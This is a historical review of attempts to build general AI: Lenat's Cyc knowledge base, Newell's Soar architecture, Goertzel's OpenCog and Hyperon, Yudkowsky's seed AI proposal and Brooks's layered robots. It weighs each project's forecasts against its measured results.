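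Such a program, however, fails outside its task. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with other subjects. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realise that the machine could still handle large parts, but that small ones might fall through. An expert system for scheduling the factory's machines would have no facts about base plates, because its builders had left them out to keep it simple.

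Finally, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that the more a program knows, the faster it can learn, and that every existing program knew too little to learn at a useful rate. They therefore proposed three stages. People would first enter a broad knowledge base by hand. The program would then learn by reading, faster than people could type in knowledge. Once it had learned everything humanity knew, it would do its own experiments.

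Cyc's designers estimated that the first stage would need fewer than a million "frames", each a record about one concept, and would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Several rough counts came to about a million. For example, 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each make 900,000, and Minsky's guess that a person stores four items an hour for the 200,000 hours before adulthood gives 800,000. The designers thought 20 to 50 per cent of the frames might be enough to make the program useful.

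The Dendral figures support only the first claim, because nearly everything in that table is specialised knowledge of chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum's evidence for the value of breadth was mostly examples of narrow programs failing, which doesn't show that a broad program would succeed. They had no measurements to show when reading would overtake typing as a way to add knowledge. They were fairly open about this, calling the evidence for specific knowledge "overwhelming" but the evidence for finishing within the century only "suggestive".

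Their estimate also counted concepts, and each concept needs many statements. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-made axioms, or roughly ten axioms per concept.

### What the staff entered

Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, looking for what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. For example, if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal. The staff also tried to generalise each fact, in this case to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

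They wrote the facts and rules, which they called assertions, in a formal language named CycL. In slightly simplified notation, an assertion that all humans are mortal looks like this:

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

CycL can express rules such as "if something is a human, then it is mortal." It also lets people mark an assertion as true by default. For example, if George Bush is in Washington, his foot is normally in Washington too, but a person could add that he has lost the foot without creating a contradiction. McCarthy and others had wanted to add this kind of default reasoning to logic.

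Every assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, which Cyc's builders call a microtheory. "Vampires don't exist" is in one context and "Dracula is a vampire" is in another, so they do not conflict. Contexts can inherit assertions from more general ones, so a context for Christianity and one for Islam can share the assertion that Abraham was a prophet but contain opposite assertions about whether God has a son. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that making all human knowledge consistent was unnecessary and probably impossible. They pointed out that physicists had made progress for decades with conflicting wave and particle models of light.

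Contexts made more work for the staff, who had to decide where each assertion belonged. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, and choosing the right one could take a trained specialist several minutes.

### From facts to an answer

One of Lenat's test cases was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although neither sentence mentions it. With rules of the kind Cyc contains, a program could reach the same answer like this:

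1. If a text reports a feeling straight after an event, the event normally caused the feeling. Napoleon's death therefore caused Wellington's sadness.
2. News of a death can only sadden people after the death has happened. Wellington was therefore sad after Napoleon had died.
3. Only living people have feelings, so Wellington was alive at that time.
4. When people die, they stay dead, so Napoleon was not alive at that time.
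5. Wellington therefore outlived Napoleon.

The first rule is a default, so the program would have to withdraw its conclusion if the next sentence stated that Wellington's horse had just died. The program also can't start until the two sentences are in CycL, and translating ordinary English into CycL requires much of the same common sense.

These five steps are easy to follow once someone has picked out the right rules. Cyc's builders wanted to avoid the useless deductions that had overwhelmed general theorem provers, so they separated the language people write assertions in from the forms the computer uses. Cyc translates an assertion into several internal forms, each suited to a different inference module. One module might handle "is a kind of" assertions by following links in a chart, while another compares dates. Cyc had about 20 modules around 1990 and eventually more than 1,100.

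A well-chosen rule can also replace many facts. It would take tens of millions of assertions to state separately, for every pair among 10,000 groups of animals and plants, that no member of one belongs to the other, such as that no mouse is a moose. Cyc can instead use one rule: two groups have no members in common unless Cyc can infer that one contains the other. The number of assertions is therefore only a rough guide to how much knowledge Cyc contains.

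### Forecasts and results

Lenat regularly gave dates for Cyc's progress. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project based on archives, interviews and old web pages, collects many of them:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The staff will encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | They turned to the knowledge that articles leave out, and rewrote much of the system around 1990 |
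| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody will think of having a computer without Cyc | Cyc remained a specialised product |
| 1990 | Cyc will know enough by 1995 to start learning largely by itself | People were still entering knowledge by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc will learn by reading and discovery within ten years | It did not become an independent learner |
| 2001 | With the public's help, Cyc will have 100 million assertions by 2007 | It had about 30 million some twenty years later |

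The knowledge base did grow, and so did its cost. The first row below comes from Lenat's 1995 article, the second from Stanford Magazine, the third from *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) and the last from Liu:

| Date | Assertions or rules | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | 100 | – |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million |
| 2016 | 15 million | – | – |
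| About 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

The project had thus used ten times the labour and four times the money of the 1987 estimate without reaching the second stage, though the figures are not strictly comparable. Shortly before 1994 the staff cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant entries, according to *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a message on an internet mailing list.

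Lenat's hypothesis implies that new knowledge should become much cheaper to add as Cyc grows. Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. (Stanford Magazine's figures imply $40 per assertion by 2002, so the two estimates probably measure different things.) The cost could have fallen because Cyc had begun to help add knowledge, or because Cycorp was by then mostly working for businesses, whose rules are often already written down and are easier to formalise than common sense. Even if Cyc did help, a sevenfold saving over decades is much less than we would expect from a program that could teach itself.

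Lenat estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 30 million rules would take around 20,000 person-years, ten times what the project used. Most assertions must therefore have been simpler than rules or entered more quickly, for example by copying and editing existing ones.

### Tests by outsiders

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994 with a long list of questions. *CYC* (Stoffer, 2000) quotes one that gives the differences in height between Tom, Dick and Harry and asks how much taller Tom is than Harry, and whether Tom can be taller than himself. Pratt could not ask Cyc most of his questions because it was unstable and worked only within a narrow range. He later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc knew soup came in eight-ounce quantities but did not know "that you die without food".

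Pratt conceded that he had expected too much. His session was short, and Cyc was much smaller than it later became. Still, the gaps he found were in the sort of knowledge that ten years of work should have supplied first. The mailing-list message expressed doubt that Cyc's threefold growth since Pratt's visit would have made a qualitative difference.

Cyc did better in 1998, when Cycorp easily won a Defense Department competition for intelligent databases, according to Stanford Magazine. A few years later it took part in Project Halo, a test funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan. Teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each had a few months to formalise 70 pages of an advanced school chemistry syllabus. Their systems then answered unseen exam questions and explained the answers. All three performed at about the level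 of the median human candidate.

Cycorp started with common-sense knowledge collected over nearly twenty years, but it did not come first. This is only weak evidence against the value of broad knowledge, because the exam mostly tested specific knowledge of chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have expected specific knowledge to matter most on such an exam. A fairer test would have asked about situations that none of the teams had prepared for.

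Goldman Sachs used Cyc for internal monitoring. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation. The system was meant to find suitable patients for a clinical study and explain why it chose each one. The project still required adding new medical information to the knowledge base and building a new interface.

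Liu argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses could have been built with standard expert systems and database methods, and finds no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over companies such as Oracle and IBM. Paying customers show that Cyc was useful, but only a comparison with the same system without its common sense would show what the common sense contributed. Cycorp published no such comparison and rarely entered Cyc in public benchmarks.

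### Why Cyc did not take off

One explanation is that people may be unable to put all of their common sense into sentences, because they learn much of it by seeing and handling things. Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer was to describe perception and movement only in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who see and move. This may be enough for understanding a newspaper, but somebody still has to notice which facts are missing. At one stage, Cyc concluded that everyone in the world was a friend of Lenat's, because everyone in its knowledge base was. The missing fact, that most people have never met Lenat, is one that people don't normally think to write down.

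The builders also had to decide how to represent time, substances, causes and beliefs, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. In *CYC*, Copeland (1997) examined Cyc's treatment of substance, causality, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem, and found the solutions disappointing. Lenat thought a clumsy choice merely made the knowledge base longer. He liked to tell how the builders of a rival Japanese system put large trees among the things with souls and small trees among the things without, and the only consequence was that they had to write down twice that trees need water. Extra entries can make up for a bad classification, but they don't fix a rule that leads to false conclusions.

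Inference was also slow, because a larger knowledge base has more possible deductions to search. Cyc had to find the relevant facts, a problem Bar-Hillel had raised about the Advice Taker. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote of this problem in 1987, "Our answer is to finesse it for now." They planned to wait until the knowledge base was large and then study how people narrow the search. The eventual remedy was the 1,100 modules, which make common patterns of reasoning fast. But programmers have to anticipate those patterns, and common sense was supposed to help with unforeseen situations.

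The whole plan depended on Cyc learning by reading, so its inability to do so did the most damage. To learn from a text, Cyc had to translate each sentence into CycL, choose the intended meaning of every word and put the result in the right context. An error could affect later deductions. Lenat expected this process to become easier as Cyc grew, with staff correcting its translations less often. Cycorp also tried to recruit the public by releasing OpenCyc, a small free version, and an online game in which players judged whether statements were true. Neither effort produced anything like the growth Lenat had forecast, and Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

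Failure at this stage could not strictly refute the hypothesis, because Lenat could always reply that Cyc did not yet know enough. In 1987 the estimate of what it needed was a fraction of a million concepts, and by 2001 he was talking about 100 million assertions. Neural networks eventually gave stronger evidence against him, though in 1987 he and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's wishful thoughts. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text without a hand-written store of common sense, so such a store is not necessary for learning by reading.

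Cycorp was also isolated. It kept most of the knowledge base and nearly all of the software private, and around 2015 it removed much of its documentation from the internet. Academics who tried the available versions found them hard to use. This secrecy helps explain why other researchers learned so little from such a large experiment. It explains Cyc's own limits less well, since the people inside Cycorp had full access and decades to improve it.

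### The case for Cyc

Lenat never accepted that there was a shortcut. He accused other researchers of "physics envy", a longing to explain thought with a few elegant equations that would fit on a T-shirt. Pratt thought Cyc's developers should improve its reasoning instead of adding more facts. In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was essentially done, and that most of what was left to add was specialized knowledge in fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

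Lenat also had defenders outside Cycorp. Stephen Wolfram, who had spent decades building a large store of computable knowledge, agreed wholeheartedly in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge. But he treated how to encode and use it as a separate question, and described Cyc's method as a very classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. One can therefore accept Lenat's view that intelligence needs a lot of knowledge without accepting that people should write it down in logic.

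In 2023, shortly before Lenat's death, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with large language models. They argued that the models were fluent but untrustworthy, because they could state falsehoods confidently and could not reliably carry out long chains of reasoning. Cyc could show every step behind a conclusion but was much worse at handling ordinary language. They suggested that Cyc could check a model's answers and generate true sentences for training it, while the model could translate between English and CycL and propose new assertions for Cyc.

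This would use a language model for the job that had delayed Cyc for decades. But if the model translated a sentence into the wrong assertion, Cyc could reason from it flawlessly and still give a wrong answer. Cyc could also check only claims for which it had relevant knowledge. Lenat and Marcus argued for the combination but offered no experiment to show that it worked better than a language model alone.

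Cycorp outlived most of the AI companies of the 1980s. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertised tens of millions of rules about the real world and promised what machine learning could not offer, including explanations of its results. According to Liu, the company had been funded entirely by commercial work since 2016 and was financially stable, but as of 2025 there was no sign that Cyc would become generally intelligent.

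## Soar, OpenCog and seed AI: fixed architectures of interacting parts

Lenat expected generality to come mainly from the amount of knowledge in Cyc. Other researchers expected it to come from the architecture, meaning the parts of a system and the way they interact, which stay the same whatever knowledge people add. Allen Newell, Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky each proposed such a design. Newell's group built and measured theirs, Goertzel's teams have built and rebuilt parts of theirs since the 1990s, and Yudkowsky described his in writing but never built it.

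### Newell's complaint about psychology

In 1972 Newell had to comment on all the papers at a psychology symposium. He admired them individually but could not fit them together. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) lists 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, which he wrote down in a few minutes, such as the illusion that makes the moon look larger near the horizon. It also lists 24 either-or questions behind the experiments, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel.

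Newell complained that psychologists never settled these questions. "Matters simply become muddier and muddier," he wrote. For example, when people hear two different series of items at once, one in each ear, they find it easier to report everything from one ear first than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this over 18 years, and Newell had just received an article with yet another explanation.

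He blamed the theories' lack of a control structure, which determines what operation the mind carries out next. People can do the same task by several methods. If a theory lists only the basic operations, a psychologist can always propose another sequence of them that fits the data.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, study every aspect of one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that takes the instructions for many different experiments and carries them out. The third idea became the main work of his last decade.

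Newell had already tried to build a general architecture in the late 1960s. His program, MERLIN, was meant to understand AI well enough to explain other AI programs, by mapping what it knew onto what it was trying to understand. According to Simon's memoir of him for the National Academy of Sciences, Newell regarded MERLIN as a failure and published only one article on it.

### How Soar works

Newell developed Soar in the early 1980s with his former doctoral students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. It kept search from the General Problem Solver (GPS) but changed the control structure. GPS tended to go from one subgoal to the next with no way to return control to the main goal. Soar's knowledge consists of if-then rules that all respond to a shared working memory, so a rule about the main goal can take effect in the middle of a subgoal.

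Suppose Soar has a five-gallon jug and a three-gallon jug, both empty, and has to get exactly one gallon into the small one. In puzzles of this kind, the operators are filling, emptying and pouring, as in an example in *NL2GenSym* (2025). Soar goes through these steps:

1. **Propose operators.** Every rule that matches working memory fires, until no more can. Some rules propose filling one of the jugs. Others can add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another.
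2. **Choose one.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences. If they single out one operator, Soar applies it and returns to the first step.
3. **Meet an impasse.** If the rules give no reason to prefer either jug, Soar cannot choose.
4. **Open a subgoal.** Soar automatically sets itself the problem of resolving the impasse, and can use all its knowledge to do so. One way is to try both choices on a copy of the situation. Filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one, refilling it and topping up the large one leaves one gallon after four steps. Filling the large jug first takes longer. The subgoal therefore returns a preference for filling the small jug.
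5. **Store the result.** Soar adds a rule, called a chunk, to prefer filling the small jug in this situation. Next time, no impasse occurs.

To find the chunk's conditions, Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result and keeps only the facts those rules used from outside the subgoal. If working memory also contained the jugs' colours, the chunk's conditions would not include them, so it would work for jugs of any colour.

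*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism. It was plausible that a single mechanism could learn many kinds of things, because an impasse can arise over almost anything, including how to carry out an operator that Soar has already chosen. Soar's learning also followed the "power law" found in people, who improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

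Chunking mainly stores what Soar has already worked out, and people still had to write the rules that proposed operators and described their effects. Four decades later, in *NL2GenSym*, language models write such rules from plain-language descriptions. Chunking can also store mistakes. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that if Soar makes an inductive guess in a subgoal, the chunk contains that guess. In the original design, chunking could not change or delete learned rules.

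### When learning makes a system slower

A new rule saves steps, but the program has to check at every step whether the rule applies. If the checking takes more time than the rule saves, the program gets slower as it learns. Researchers call this the utility problem. Steven Minton found it in PRODIGY, another problem solver from Carnegie Mellon University. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measured it in Soar.

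They ran eight tasks before and after learning and measured the time Soar spent matching rules against working memory:

| Task | Actions fell by a factor of | Matching time per action rose by a factor of | Total matching time after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 4 times as long |
| Two queens | 5.2 | 17 | 3 times as long |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 1.2 times as long |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 7 | About the same |
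| Farmer crossing a river | 11.1 | 2.2 | One fifth |
| Water jugs | 9.1 | 1.8 | One fifth |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | One fifth |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | One tenth |

Soar needed far fewer actions in every task, but in the magic square, just five chunks made each action take 25 times as long.

In the grid task, for example, Soar has to find a route between two points that are four steps apart, and every point has four neighbours. The chunk it learns is roughly "if a path of four steps leads from here to the goal, prefer the first step of that path". To check this condition, the program looks at 4 partial paths of one step, 16 of two steps, 64 of three and 256 of four, or 340 in total. The original search had to consider only four moves per step. The combinatorial explosion had moved from the search to the matching of rules, where Soar could no longer use its knowledge to guide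 the process.

To fix this, Tambe and colleagues restricted the notation. Each point now had one neighbour above, one below, one to the left and one to the right, instead of an unordered set of neighbours. The chunk then described a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and checking it took only four partial matches. In the magic square, learning had increased total running time from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds. With the restricted notation, learning reduced it from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds.

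However, each chunk covered less. In the grid, it takes 25 narrow chunks to cover the same destinations as one broad chunk, although checking all 25 still takes less computation. Soar learned 142 chunks in the grid experiment instead of 17, and the researchers had to choose extra training problems by hand to fill the gaps. In the worst case they analysed, a branching tree where every endpoint matters, checking all the narrow chunks takes as much computation as checking the broad one, and the narrow chunks' only advantage is that the computation grows gradually.

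Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only the four slow tasks, out of several dozen in the project's history. But a general system has to keep working on tasks its builders haven't examined, and they could not guarantee this with the original notation. Ernst and Newell had found a similar conflict in GPS, where a richer notation made the methods less effective.

### From a theory of intelligence to simulated pilots

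Soar's largest early application was TacAir-Soar, which flew aircraft in military simulations. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, TacAir-Soar could carry out most of the missions the United States military flew in fixed-wing aircraft. It tracked the situation around it, communicated with people and other simulated pilots, and accepted new orders in flight. In a 48-hour exercise in October 1997, it flew more than 700 missions.

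This was a much harder test than water jugs, because a pilot has to pursue several goals at once and react in time. However, TacAir-Soar's developers had written more than 5,000 rules for it, based on what military experts told them. They described its main innovation as "scale and integration". Its success showed that Soar was a good way to organise a large body of expert knowledge, but the project did not test whether Soar could acquire such knowledge in a field nobody had prepared it for.

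Soar became known mainly as a tool for building such agents and for modelling human behaviour, though Newell had hoped for more. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he presented it as "a candidate unified theory" of the mind, and argued that there would have to be many such theories before psychologists found the right one. Laird never gave up the larger aim. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), he writes that Soar's main goal is general AI agents, while the ACT-R architecture was developed mainly to model human behaviour.

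Laird's group gave up the idea of a single learning mechanism. By 2008 they had added reinforcement learning, which adjusts preferences according to rewards, and separate long-term memories for facts and for past events. The additions made Soar more capable but weakened the original hypothesis that chunking could be the basis of all learning.

The field did not settle on one architecture. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) covered 84 architectures, 49 of them still under active development, and estimated the total at several hundred. They also found more than 900 practical projects, so many of these systems were useful for something. But Newell had wanted architectures to bring separate results together, and hundreds of architectures with different parts can be as hard to combine as the 59 phenomena he had listed. In 2017, the leaders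 of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma published a "standard model of the mind" that set out what they agreed on. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares the mechanisms of Soar and similar architectures with those of agents built on language models.

### How to test a combination

Researchers usually find out what each part of an architecture contributes through ablation, which means removing one part and measuring what is lost. Tambe and colleagues did this when they compared Soar with and without chunks, but they tested only that one part.

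PRODIGY's developers ran a better test of whether combining modules helps. One module made simplified versions of a problem and used them to guide the search. Another analysed completed searches and learned rules for controlling later ones. *Integrating abstraction and explanation-based learning in PRODIGY* (1991) reports that the two modules together improved performance in ways that neither could alone. This is good evidence that the modules helped each other, at least on the problems tested.

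Researchers also need to compare a part with a simpler replacement. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* uses a theory of problem structure to predict when PRODIGY's learning module will speed up its search. It also predicts that a program called STATIC, which only analyses the problem's definition in advance, can do as well in some cases. In those cases, an ablation would correctly show that the learning module helped, but not that PRODIGY needed to learn from experience.

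A comparable test of Soar as a whole would be to give Soar and an ordinary rule-based program the same rules, then test both on unfamiliar problems. If Soar did better, the advantage would have to come from its impasses, subgoals and chunks.

### Goertzel's line of systems

Goertzel combined parts for a different reason. He thought that no single known method could produce general intelligence, but that several might if they shared a memory and helped each other.

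He first tried this at a New York company, later called Webmind, which he co-founded in the late 1990s. It closed in 2001, after the collapse in technology shares cut off its funding. Goertzel and some of his colleagues then began a new design called Novamente. In 2008 they released part of its code as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project. Around 2020 the developers began to replace OpenCog with a new system, Hyperon.

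At the centre of OpenCog is a shared store called the AtomSpace. It consists of nodes, which stand for things or concepts, and links between them. For example, a link might connect "ball" to "rolls". Each item carries numbers for how strongly the system believes it and how much evidence it has. Other numbers show how important the item is at the moment. Several components read from the store and write to it:

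- Probabilistic Logic Networks draw uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts.
- MOSES creates small programs, tests them and varies the best ones to produce better ones.
- The attention system passes importance between items as if it were money, so that items connected with recent successes become easier to find.
- A motivation system chooses goals for a robot or a character in a virtual world.

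The reasoning component works with proportions. Suppose it has to estimate how likely a toy from a box is to roll. 80 per cent of the toys in the box are balls, and 90 per cent of all balls roll. Of all the objects represented in the system, half are balls and 60 per cent roll. Balls that roll make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the toys. For the 20 per cent of toys that are not balls, the system uses the rate among non-balls in general. Rolling balls are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all objects, so rolling non-balls are 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. Non-balls make up half of all objects, so 30 per cent of them roll. The estimate is therefore 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

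This calculation assumes that the balls and non-balls in the box are typical of those elsewhere. If the box contains mostly flat balls and building blocks, the answer will be wrong. The system also has to choose what to reason about. With a million items in the store, it might try to connect about a trillion ordered pairs.

### The claim of cognitive synergy

Goertzel's answer to the combinatorial explosion was what he called cognitive synergy. Each method runs into its own explosion, and when one gets stuck, the others should supply what it lacks. If the attention system narrows a million items to the thousand most important, the reasoning component has only a million pairs to consider. Reasoning can rule out some of the programs that MOSES would otherwise have to test, and MOSES can find patterns for the reasoning component to draw conclusions from.

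The argument is reasonable, and PRODIGY is a small example of such mutual help, but every step depends on another component already working well. The attention system can only pick the right thousand items if it has learned what is relevant. Bar-Hillel raised the same problem about the Advice Taker. If the attention system learns this from the reasoning component's successes, the reasoning component must first succeed without much guidance. A weak component can also fill the shared store with bad conclusions that the others then use.

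Cognitive synergy should be easy to test. If it exists, removing the attention system should reduce performance by much more than that system's share. The full system should also beat the best single component given the same computing time, by a margin that grows as the problems get harder.

Goertzel has argued that such tests may show little until a system is nearly complete, because half of the parts would produce far less than half of the intelligence. He also thought that for almost any intermediate test, someone could write a specialised program that did better than an unfinished general one. He may be right, since an aeroplane does not fly at all until it is nearly complete. But then investors and other researchers would have no way to tell an unfinished system that will eventually work from one that never will, because both would produce the same disappointing results.

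### Dates and results

Goertzel's 2006 talk was called "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try". The "singularity" is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people transform the world. Goertzel could fairly say that governments and investors never tried hard enough. A later roadmap for OpenCog put human-level intelligence at about 2020. In 2024, after both dates had passed without human-level AGI, he said it was plausible within three to eight years.

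The systems produced some useful and entertaining results. In the late 2000s, Novamente's software controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks from human players by imitation and reward. Researchers used MOSES to look for patterns in genetic data, and Hanson Robotics used parts of OpenCog in its humanoid robots. None of these applications needed all the main components to work closely together on many kinds of problems, so they provide little evidence for or against cognitive synergy.

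Goertzel attributed the slow progress mainly to a lack of money and programmers, and to the state of the software, which developers found hard to use and hard to run on many computers at once. These problems make it difficult to say whether OpenCog's design itself was at fault. But Webmind had employed more than a hundred people at its peak, so money and programmers were not always scarce. And although Goertzel's explanation may account for the lack of results, it gives no reason to expect that a larger project would succeed.

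Hyperon's developers intended it to remove the practical obstacles. Its programming language, MeTTa, lets the system store programs in the AtomSpace alongside facts, so that programs can examine and rewrite each other. The developers released an alpha version in 2024, and in 2025 much of their work still went into making the language and the AtomSpace faster. In 2026, some 25 years after Webmind, Hyperon was still a research platform, and its developers were still working on the foundations they would need to test the original idea on a large scale.

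Language models, meanwhile, achieved much of the breadth Goertzel had wanted, using a more uniform design. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argued that improving such models step by step was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI. He thought their abilities were limited to the very wide range of tasks represented on the internet, and that many of their weaknesses came from missing parts in their architecture. But he thought they could be an important component of a larger system such as Hyperon.

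Goertzel's argument was about the models of mid-2023, and he expected their individual abilities to keep improving. To support Hyperon, his alternative, he would need to show that a language model inside it solves problems that the same model cannot solve with ordinary tools and the same computing power.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a program that would improve itself. He described the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). A seed AI could start out less intelligent than a person, as long as it understood its own code well enough to improve it. The improved version could then make further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement.

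Yudkowsky proposed giving the program a built-in sense for code, which Eurisko had lacked. People have large areas of the brain for vision, so they recognise a chair without effort, but programmers have to work out slowly what a page of code does. A program with a sense for code might notice a repeated pattern or an unnecessary step as easily as people notice a shape.

In a second paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007 in a book that Goertzel co-edited, Yudkowsky set out the general theory. Like Lenat, he accused AI researchers of "physics envy". He thought intelligence required many specialised parts, on five levels:

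| Level | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Carries out the basic operations, as nerve cells do in the brain | The program's instructions |
| Sensory modalities | Pick out features and create mental images | Seeing or imagining an outline |
| Concepts | Capture what many experiences have in common | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts into something new | "Triangular light bulb" |
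| Deliberation | Arranges thoughts into explanations, predictions and plans | Working out how to make such a bulb |

Most people can picture a triangular light bulb, though they have probably never seen one. Yudkowsky thought they could do this because the concept "triangular" can change a mental image of a bulb. A traditional symbolic program might have only the labels "triangular" and "light bulb", with no image for either to change. He believed that earlier AI had failed because researchers tried to program concepts and thoughts directly, without the lower levels that give them content.

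This is a sensible description of what a mind might need, but it is not specific enough for a programmer to implement. Yudkowsky did not give an algorithm for learning "triangular" from examples, for applying it to an image of a bulb, or for choosing the next thought. He also did not specify how the sense for code, the most original part of the design, would represent what a program does. The institute started work on a programming language, Flare, but abandoned it, and never built a seed AI.

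The argument for rapid self-improvement also depended on how large each improvement would be relative to the one before, which nobody had measured. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability and each improvement makes possible another half as large, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two units. If each improvement is instead 10 per cent larger than the last, the total grows without limit. The program improves itself recursively in both cases. The five levels give no reason to expect one ratio rather than the other, and in Eurisko the gains had tapered off.

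Researchers could not run an ablation on a program that does not exist, but they could have tested parts of the design. They could have built the sense for code by itself and measured whether it helped a program find bugs or make other programs faster. If it did, they could then have let the program improve that sense and checked whether the second round of improvements was larger than the first. This second experiment would have been necessary because a tool that improves other programs may be unable to improve itself.

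Yudkowsky rejected most of this work within a few years. He told readers to treat his early writings as obsolete. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he criticised his younger self for trying to design an AI without a precise understanding of what intelligence does. He had come to think this understanding should start from the mathematics of probability and decisions. In "Dreams of AI Design", also from 2008, he criticised people who list the parts of a mind and mistake the list for a design. By then he had turned from building a seed AI to studying how to make one safe.

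## Layered robots and brain simulation: designs copied from nature

By 2008 Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wanted to build a mind first had to understand what intelligence does. Evolution produced minds without any such understanding, and two researchers hoped to follow its example. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, worked in the same order as evolution, starting with robots that behaved like insects. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to copy the brain cell by cell.

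### The argument from evolution

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued from the timeline of evolution that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago and insects 450 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form appeared only 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago.

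He also considered the opposite interpretation, that progress sped up because evolution had produced symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip insect-level intelligence and start with symbols. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Some three billion years passed before any animal had eyes or legs, so most of evolution's history went into single cells rather than perception and movement. A step may also take a long time to evolve because it depends on a rare accident, in which case the delay is a poor guide to how hard the result is to build.

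### Avoid, wander, explore

The usual control program for a mobile robot worked in stages. It turned sensor readings into a model of the world, used the model to plan the robot's actions, and then carried them out. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that the robot could do nothing until every stage was built, and that changing one stage could force changes in the stages next to it.

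Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, numbered from 0: avoiding objects, wandering, exploring, building maps, noticing changes, reasoning about identifiable objects, carrying out plans that change the world, and predicting how objects behave. The builders would get level 0 working on a real robot, leave it unchanged, and add a layer for level 1 on top. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture, because each layer subsumes, or takes over, the role of the layers below it.

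A layer consists of small modules that all run at the same time. They send each other short messages along fixed wires and have no shared memory. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by inhibiting a module, which briefly blocks the module's output, or by suppressing it, which replaces the module's input with a message from the higher layer.

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers:

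| Layer | What it does | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0: avoid | Treats every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance. Moves the robot if the total force is large, and stops it if something is straight ahead | – |
| 1: wander | Picks a random direction about every ten seconds and adds it to the forces from layer 0 | Layer 0's command to move away |
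| 2: explore | Looks for a distant open space when the robot has been idle, then steers towards it and uses the wheels to measure progress | Layer 1's random direction |

Suppose layer 1 randomly picks north, with strength 1, while a table to the east pushes the robot west with strength 0.5. The sum points about 27 degrees west of north. This direction replaces layer 0's command, which would have sent the robot due west. If layer 2 then finds an open space to the north, its direction replaces the random one but is added to the table's push in the same way, so the robot still steers around the table. The emergency stop keeps working throughout. If layer 2 stops sending directions, the robot goes back to wandering.

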